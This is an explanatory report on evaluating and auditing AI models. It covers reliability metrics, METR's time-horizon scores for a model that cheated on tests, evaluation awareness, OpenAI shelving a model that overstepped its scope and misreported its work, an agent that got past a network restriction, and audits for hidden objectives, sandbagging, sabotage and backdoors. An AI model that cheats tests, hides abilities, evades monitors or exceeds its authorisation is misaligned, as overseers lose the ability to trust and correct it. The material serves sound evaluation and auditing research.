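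Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. An assessor marks 250 questions as risky, including 180 of the 200 that the model would get wrong. A user who accepts only the other 750 answers gets 20 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 20% to under 3%. However, the user also loses 70 correct answers. The assessor learned from past questions, so its forecasts depend on future questions being similar.

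An assessor may be as hard to understand as the model it forecasts. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a more legible method, called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the method, explains how it works:

1. Language models rate each question in a large collection, using written rubrics for the kinds of thinking and knowledge it demands. This puts questions from many benchmarks on the same scales.
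2. Researchers run the model they are studying on the collection and see how its success depends on the level of each demand.
3. They rate a new question in the same way and predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

If a model usually manages level 3 on a reasoning scale and fails at level 4, and a tax question needs level 4, a user can predict that the model will fail and see why. The method works best if tasks get harder for the model as the demands described in the rubrics increase, which isn't always the case. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of leading systems "jagged", because the systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture.

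### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers should measure an agent's reliability separately from its average score. They propose twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tried these on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks and 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files.

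One consistency measure gives a task the score (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes in five attempts score 1. Five failures also score 1, because a user can learn not to give the agent that task. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

For predictability, the researchers asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task. They checked whether its confidence matched its success rate (calibration) and whether it was more confident after successes than after failures (discrimination). An agent that reports 90% confidence every time and succeeds 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which tasks it got wrong. The overall predictability measure combines the two:

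1 − average of (confidence − result)²

An agent's confidence reports can be scored as 1 minus the average squared difference between its stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always reports 90% confidence would score 1 − (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.91. This score is high even though the reports don't help find the agent's mistakes, since they are the same for successes and failures.

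The measure is also narrower than ordinary predictability, because the agent gives its confidence only after it has acted. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A low-confidence warning would have come too late. PredictaBoard's forecasts come before the model starts, when someone can still give the task to a person.

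Across 24 months of releases, the agents' average scores rose much faster than their reliability, which improved a little on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination improved only on the airline tasks. On the general tasks, some of the newest models discriminated worse than older ones. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to solve a problem. Some of the variation between attempts comes from the rounding differences that also make training hard to repeat.

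Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. They set severity at 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one in 4% of tasks. Many users would find the first rate alarming but the second tolerable. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide poor safety, but the safety score itself doesn't distinguish rare serious violations from more frequent minor ones. Readers therefore need separate figures for frequency and severity.

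The study is also limited because it covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relies on a language model to judge violations. Its newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't show whether the GPT-6 models are more reliable.

### One model with three scores

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got three very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same tests.

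METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, the testers give the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. They then calculate the horizon from how often it completes each one. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Anyone who needs it to succeed 99% of the time would have to give it much shorter tasks.

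GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The time horizon depends on how the testers count those attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
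| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants honest work, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it fairly. Counting cheating as success probably overestimates its ability, because finding a loophole in a test is a different skill from doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

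METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another team might get different results from the same tasks.

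### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it, which could make it look safer than it is. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

Newer models show more evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness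 than GPT-6 Astra. Eight days earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had shown the most such signs among recent Claude models.

Suppose testers run 1,000 trials without a failure, but the model recognises 206 of them as tests. Discarding those leaves 794 trials and raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.30% to 0.38%. This small correction is enough only if the testers know which trials to discard and the remaining ones are still typical. Testers usually look for signs of recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave may also be the easiest to recognise, so the testers may discard the trials they most need. If the model recognises every trial, the tests give no bound on its behaviour in real use unless the testers can show that recognition doesn't change that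 behaviour.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have anyway. Testers need separate evidence of whether recognition changed its behaviour, and that evidence can be hard to interpret. On OpenAI's own biology tests, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some measures, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and performed below its ability. The two sets of tests may instead have measured different skills.

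METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less in tests, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release can't determine whether such a model is well behaved or just good at looking well behaved, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

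### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain was also dissatisfied with how the model told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, or did not accurately report what it had done.

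Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model, though worse in some ways, was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Users could have been more confident of the outcome but less sure what actions the model would take to reach it.

These two changes may well be connected. An agent that needs a file it has no permission to open can stop and ask or look for another way to finish the job. Training that discourages giving up may also discourage stopping to ask. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

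OpenAI held back a more capable model because it could not rely on the model to stay within a limit. The tests were useful even if the model recognised some of them. A model that knows it is being tested would be more likely to hide overstepping a limit than to exaggerate it, so the failures are probably real. To judge whether OpenAI chose the right threshold, outsiders would need to know how often the model overstepped and what rate OpenAI would have accepted.

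OpenAI released a successor seven weeks later. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Honest reporting was one of GPT-6.1 Astra's failures, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse at it than the model customers already had.

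### The case for testing

Testing has the great practical advantage of needing no theory of how the network works. The ten applicants exposed the bank's model although nobody could explain its weights. Other people can also repeat a test, often with only access to the service, and if their results differ, they have a specific discrepancy to argue about.

The tests themselves benefit from open review. Outside researchers found the 24 faulty airline tasks because the benchmark was public, and a person can check a customer-service task far more easily than a network's weights. But a developer may train a model on published tests, deliberately or by accident, and the model's scores are then less useful for predicting its performance on new tasks.

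Developers can also continue testing a system after release by monitoring it. If the system fails in 0.3% of uses, 10,000 monitored uses will contain about 30 failures. Because these cases come from real use, developers don't have to assume that test cases resemble real use or that the system behaves as it did in the laboratory. Monitoring also picks up changes that no earlier test could have covered, such as new kinds of customer or a redesigned database.

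Monitoring can detect a failure only after it has begun. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline during training got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A response that quick is enough to correct many mistakes, but it would come too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take only seconds.

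The monitor also has to detect failures. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning its models write down, and the company says GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Reviewers with white-box access can look for evidence of failures in the network's internal values as well as in what the model writes.

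## Auditing the inside of a trained network

Besides submitting test applications, an expert witness with white-box access to the bank's network could read its internal values, change some of them while it processes an application, or retrain it to see what it learns easily.

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a vector. A large language model produces a vector of several thousand numbers for every token at every layer. These numbers have no labels and are hard to make sense of. Interpretability is the study of how to explain a network's behaviour from these numbers and from its weights.

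### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a particular piece of information is present in a network's internal values. Suppose the expert wants to know whether the bank's network keeps track of which applicants live in Ann's district:

1. Run the network on several thousand applications and record the vector *x* at one layer for each.
2. Find a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *w*·*x* + *b* positive for applicants from the district and negative for everyone else. (The dot means multiplying each number in *x* by the matching weight and adding the results.)
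3. Check the rule on new applications.

If the probe classifies nearly all the new applications correctly, the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it in its decision. To find out, the expert has to move *x* along the direction of *w* until the probe's output flips, let the network finish its calculation from there, and see whether the decision changes. If Ann's refusal becomes an approval, the network relies on something in that direction. If the decision stays the same, the network may not use the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

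Probes can also provide early warnings. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) used them on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, to estimate before each tool call whether the agent needed a tool and how risky the call would be. A warning at that point could stop a harmful action that ordinary monitoring would catch too late. The paper does not claim that the signals control what the agent does. Showing that would require interventions while the model is generating its output.

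A probe tests only for a property that someone chose in advance, and training it requires labelled examples with and without that property. An auditor who never suspected the address would not build a probe for it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate features without anyone specifying them in advance. It rests on the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its internal values, not as a single number, and that it can fit in many more directions than it has numbers. The SAE approximates each internal vector as a sum of a few features:

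*x* ≈ *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active on the current token. There may be tens of thousands of features, but nearly all the *f*s should be zero for any one token. Training adjusts the SAE on a huge number of recorded vectors to make this quantity small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|)

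The left-hand part is the reconstruction error. The right-hand part is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

Suppose an SAE can reconstruct the vector *x* = (3, 4) using the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can do this perfectly with 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or with 5 times the third alone, for a penalty of 5λ. Training favors the single feature because its penalty is lower.

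To find out what the feature means, a person or a language model usually reads the texts on which it is most active and gives it a name. This name is a guess, which is again tested by intervening, either by setting the feature to zero or by turning it up, and watching what the network does. If removing a feature called "poor district" gets Ann her loan and doesn't change the decision on Ben's, the name is probably about right.

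In this example, the network may really have combined two separate things, in amounts 3 and 4, and the penalty may have made the SAE represent them as one feature that the network doesn't use. With real vectors, the reconstruction is also never perfect, and an auditor who looks only at the features can't see what is in the remainder, *x* − *x̂*.

### Tracing the path from input to output

Probes and SAEs describe the network's state at one place. To find out which places matter for a decision, researchers copy internal values from one run into another, a method they call activation patching or causal tracing. Ann and Ben suit it well, because their applications differ only in the postcode. Suppose a network gives them the same scores as the simple formula did, 40 for Ann and 60 for Ben:

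1. Run the network on both applications and save all the internal values.
2. Run Ann's application again, but replace the values at one place with those from Ben's run.
3. Let the network finish, and calculate (new score − 40) / (60 − 40).

If Ann's new score is 55, that place accounts for 75% of the difference between them. Repeating this at every place maps the route from the postcode to the decision. The expert can then edit the network along that route, for instance by removing a connection, and check with other applicants' data that the penalty has gone and nothing else has changed.

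The map covers only this pair of applications, and the network may process a different pair differently. Duplicate copies of information can also mislead the expert. If the network records the district in two places and rejects an applicant when either one marks them, replacing one at a time won't change the decision, so neither will seem to matter.

### The search for a hidden aim

With Ann and Ben, the expert knows what to look for, but finding a behaviour that nobody has described is much harder. In March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which four teams searched a model for an aim that other researchers had trained it to pursue and conceal.

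*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chatbot was trained to please reward models, and rebuilds it on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human raters, and a chatbot can learn to exploit flaws in those scores. Training began with synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. Further training rewarded the chatbot for exploiting most of these biases, and a final round taught it not to admit any of this.

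The researchers kept five biases out of the reward stage, and the rebuilt model exploited those as well. Its training text had described them, but it was never rewarded for acting on them. This is decent evidence that the model had acquired a general aim rather than just a collection of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. When Marks and colleagues had the original model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 1.2% when they had it write the user's next message. Both methods failed almost completely on the rebuilt model.

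It is hard to tell how much of the success came from examining the training data and how much from examining the network. When Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, it found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. But the training data, unlike the bank's loan records, contained documents that described the biases outright, so anyone who found them had the answer more or less in writing. Even the SAE in the original experiment had been trained on those documents.

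Sheshadri and colleagues' replication is a cleaner test of the network alone, because it used a standard SAE that had not been trained on the documents. One feature was active just where the model exploited a bias, whether by adding a country's population in brackets or by telling the user to vote. In the original Llama, though, the same feature was active mostly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers knew what they were looking for when they picked it from the 20 most active features, and they say they can't tell whether it would have helped a team that didn't know.

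### Agents as auditors

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can rerun it with a fresh AI agent as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from 2025, describes an investigator agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one case, the interpretability readings led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. This order makes sense because questioning the model will expose a wrongly labelled feature.

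The agent won Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to settle on an early idea and stick to it. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had also used the game to develop it. A second agent, which held many probing conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious conversations it produced.

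That conversational approach led to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool that anyone can use to test a model without access to its weights. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to test whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer. An auditor model then plays the employer and invents the emails and files, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the conversation. In a pilot, five auditor models each used 111 instructions to test 14 target models, producing 555 conversations per target.

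Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, not as absolute measures of one model's behaviour. It also suspected that some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores were slightly too good because the model could recognise tests.

### White-box tools against plain questioning

AuditBench is the largest comparison so far of what these tools add. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on demonstrations of it or on documents describing it, and then trained the model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models in total. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the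 planted behaviour.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Behaviour among its ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the model writes the user's next message, from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's answers, from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
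| Summaries of Petri conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Internal values shifted towards "honesty" | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't need access to the network's internals. They worked because a helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Shifting the model towards honesty hindered the audit, because the model then often reported faults it didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

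White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points.

Results varied by model. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, which pointed it to features about governance and regulation. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16. On a model that cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the SAE revealed a feature about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent was therefore partly at fault, and a better one might learn more from the same readings.

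White-box tools, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), may look better than they are if the agents using them also get to ask more questions. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by giving every method the same record of questions and answers. When models explained their decisions truthfully, plain prompting matched or beat every white-box method. White-box access helped only when the method isolated the features that drove the decision.

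This makes sense, since an auditor has less need to look inside a model that describes its own behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a model stated its bias and how often a black-box audit detected it. White-box tools should help most with models that don't describe their own behaviour, but so far the results there are discouraging too. The tools failed on AuditBench's concealing models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports no clear gains for agents from activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal values in words.

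### False alarms

Every AuditBench model has something to find, and an agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right. The success rates therefore don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. Two smaller experiments measured this by including harmless models among those audited.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute in detecting models that sandbag, meaning they hide an ability during tests. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that didn't, and gave the harmless ones odd habits to make them look suspicious. The other team had 160 hours of work to tell them apart. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Linear probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the odd habits, and the team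 couldn't tell which warnings to trust.

A test in January 2026 had a much better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a light version of Anthropic's own audit. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model.

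The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intentions, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The auditor found this evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

These sabotaging models did not try to hide, and nobody had designed the harmless models to look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues' game is closer to what an auditor would face from a dishonest developer. Each experiment used five models, too few to give a dependable error rate. The successful audit used only conversations and no interpretability tools.

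### Retraining a model to see what it learns quickly

Taylor and colleagues had more success when they let the auditors train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single worked example from a test restored its full performance on that test. This may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. It worked less well for catching sandbaggers, because the example sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still got three of the five wrong.

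Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use the speed of learning itself as evidence. A model that already has a behaviour in some narrow setting should need only a small push to show it everywhere, whereas another model has to learn it from scratch. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, attaches a small set of extra weights to the model, and trains only a random fraction of them. The measure is

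*R* = (score after training the fraction) / (score after training all the extra weights)

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. If *R* is much higher than for a comparison model or an unrelated behaviour, the model probably had the behaviour already. The fraction has to be right: with too few weights nothing learns, and with too many everything does.

The method separated seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, although Kane and colleagues had picked models that showed their behaviour clearly. It also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Other researchers had used a huge automated search for prompts to discover that the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. With 5% of the extra weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two behaviours the search had never found,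 lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, which is an advantage over questioning, but does need to suspect the behaviour to think of collecting the examples. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. They point out that it could work through the retraining services some companies sell, in which case the auditor wouldn't need to see the weights.

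### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some hidden behaviour, and then an audit finds nothing. If the audit would have found the behaviour 58% of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, and never raises false alarms, the chance that the behaviour is there falls to

(0.2 × 0.42) / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 9.5%

On AuditBench's hardest models, the tools succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average. At that rate, if there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 16%, which hardly justifies the effort. Repeating the audit helps less than an independent check would, because the same tools tend to miss the same things. For example, one AuditBench behaviour was to give only praise to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent find it.

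Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they come from planted behaviours. Researchers plant a behaviour through short, narrow training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the network. A behaviour that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread across more of the network. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on planted behaviours vary with the training method, and that nobody knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

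Inspecting a trained network also has a limit that better tools won't remove. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain training methods, some backdoors cannot be found efficiently even with the weights. This is one reason to want evidence of how a model was trained, such as a replay of the training, as well as an inspection of the result.

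The theorem doesn't cover every backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. If the model can learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, a defender who has the weights and as many similar labelled examples can also learn the rule behind the trigger, by training a model of their own. An auditor who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has no such examples, and Kaneko makes no claim about detecting backdoors.

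### Could interpretability certify a model?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his ambition to develop something like a brain scan that would very probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. His target was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

The following month, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a post called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doubted that either interpretability or black-box testing would become highly reliable, and argued for using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

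Researchers remain both hopeful and doubtful in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that it should be hard for a model to hide deception from a capable enough agent with varied tools, but concedes that current tools don't yet help agents much. Sheshadri and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that nobody knows which of their training methods best imitates future models, so a tool that has succeeded on only one kind of model can create false confidence. Kane and colleagues propose combining their retraining method with others, arguing that methods that work differently are less likely to fail together.

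The evidence so far supports Nanda's view. Even if Anthropic met Amodei's target, the result would not be a certificate, because a method that detects most problems still misses some. To certify a model, an auditor would need to know how often the method misses behaviours that arise naturally. Measuring that requires a model whose natural hidden behaviours are all known, and no such model exists. Researchers can test a method on behaviours already found by other means, as Kane and colleagues did with Qwen's imaginary code runs, but those are probably the easier ones to find.

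## Proving that a network has a property

A proof covers every permitted input, while tests leave some inputs untried and audits can miss hidden behaviour. To prove a property, a reviewer needs a specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must not do), a mathematical model of the system, and an argument that the model meets the specification for every permitted input.

For the two-weight version of the bank's model, this is easy. The specification could be that changing the postcode never changes the decision. If *w*₂, the weight on the postcode, is 0, the argument takes one line: the postcode adds nothing to the score, so both postcodes get the same score at every income. If *w*₂ is −20, the specification is false, and Ann and Ben are a counterexample. (Zero-knowledge proofs are a different thing, since they prove that a provider ran a certain computation, whether or not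 it is safe.)

### Bounding the output of a small network

The argument gets harder once the network has nodes between its inputs and its output. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1:

*y* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

Each max is one node, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is either on or off. Suppose the specification requires that *y* never exceed 1.5.

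The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each part separately. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first node outputs between 0 and 1. The second node has the same range, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The real maximum is 1, because the first node outputs 1 only when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, and then the second node outputs 0. Interval bounds don't capture this connection between the nodes.

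Splitting the inputs into cases restores it. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second node outputs 0, so *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first node outputs 0, so *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 1.

A network with *n* nodes can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which is also why testers can't cover every on-off pattern. A method called branch and bound avoids checking some of them by calculating a bound first and splitting only the cases where the bound is too loose.

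Tighter bounds also reduce the splitting. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Using this line for both nodes gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the proof needs no cases. Proofs are rarely this neat in a deep network, where the gap between each node and its line makes the final bound looser.

### What verification tools can handle

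Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best entrants have converged on straight-line bounds combined with branch and bound, running on GPUs. The 2025 problems included these:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools tried to prove |
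|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable for whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Image-recognising transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every colour value |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to some or all of the pixels |

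The last row shows the largest network that the tools were run on, though they may not have succeeded on it. K2-Horizon's largest model has about 2,700 times as many parameters as that network. The people who proposed the transformers had shrunk them to two or three layers to make verification possible, and the models labelled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,493 problems in the main part of the competition and found a counterexample in another 1,082. Most of the properties concern small changes to a known input, so a proof that a photograph of a stop sign keeps its label under slight noise doesn't cover a different photograph of the same sign.

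The sentence classifiers come closest to people's concerns about chatbots. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the small classifier labels those numbers. The tools verify only the classifier. If an unusual wording produces numbers outside the box covered by the proof, the proof doesn't apply to it.

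Verification tools can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation, which is a test and not a proof. The organisers counted 55 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with seven for all the other tools together. They also found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. Similarly, a proof about exact arithmetic doesn't automatically cover the rounded arithmetic a chip performs.

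The competition has since held another round, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), so current tools may do better than the 2025 figures show. Other researchers want to prove claims about a network's internal parts. An explanation found by activation patching covers only the inputs the researcher tested, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend such findings to every input in a region around them. Its methods are for language models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards.

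### Rice's theorem

Better tools won't get around Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect checker for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof turns such a checker into a solution to Turing's halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the bank's customer list.
2. Take any program *M* and any input *w*. Nobody has told us whether *M* eventually stops when it runs on *w*.
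3. Write a new program that silently runs *M* on *w* and, if *M* stops, prints the customer list.
4. Give the new program to the checker. It prints the list exactly when *M* stops, so the checker's verdict settles whether *M* stops.

Turing proved that no program can settle this for every *M* and *w*, so the checker can't exist. For another property, step 3 must end with a behaviour that the checker would have to judge differently from running for ever without producing output.

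The theorem applies only to a checker that must give the right answer for every program, so it doesn't rule out the proof about the bank's formula. It also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A regulator who refused to approve any system with that result would reject some safe systems but would never approve an unsafe one.

The theorem also does not apply to a fixed network with finitely many possible inputs, because a computer can try them all. If the bank's simple model accepts incomes in whole thousands from 0 to 500, and a postcode of 0 or 1, it has only 1,002 possible inputs. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible prompts of just four tokens. Checking them all at a billion per second would take over 3,000 years.

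### How hard the finite problems are

Trying every input is the crudest method, and the proof that *y* ≤ 1 worked without it. Complexity theory studies how much any method can improve on trying every input in the hardest cases.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proposed solution is an input that violates the property, and checking it means running the network once. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

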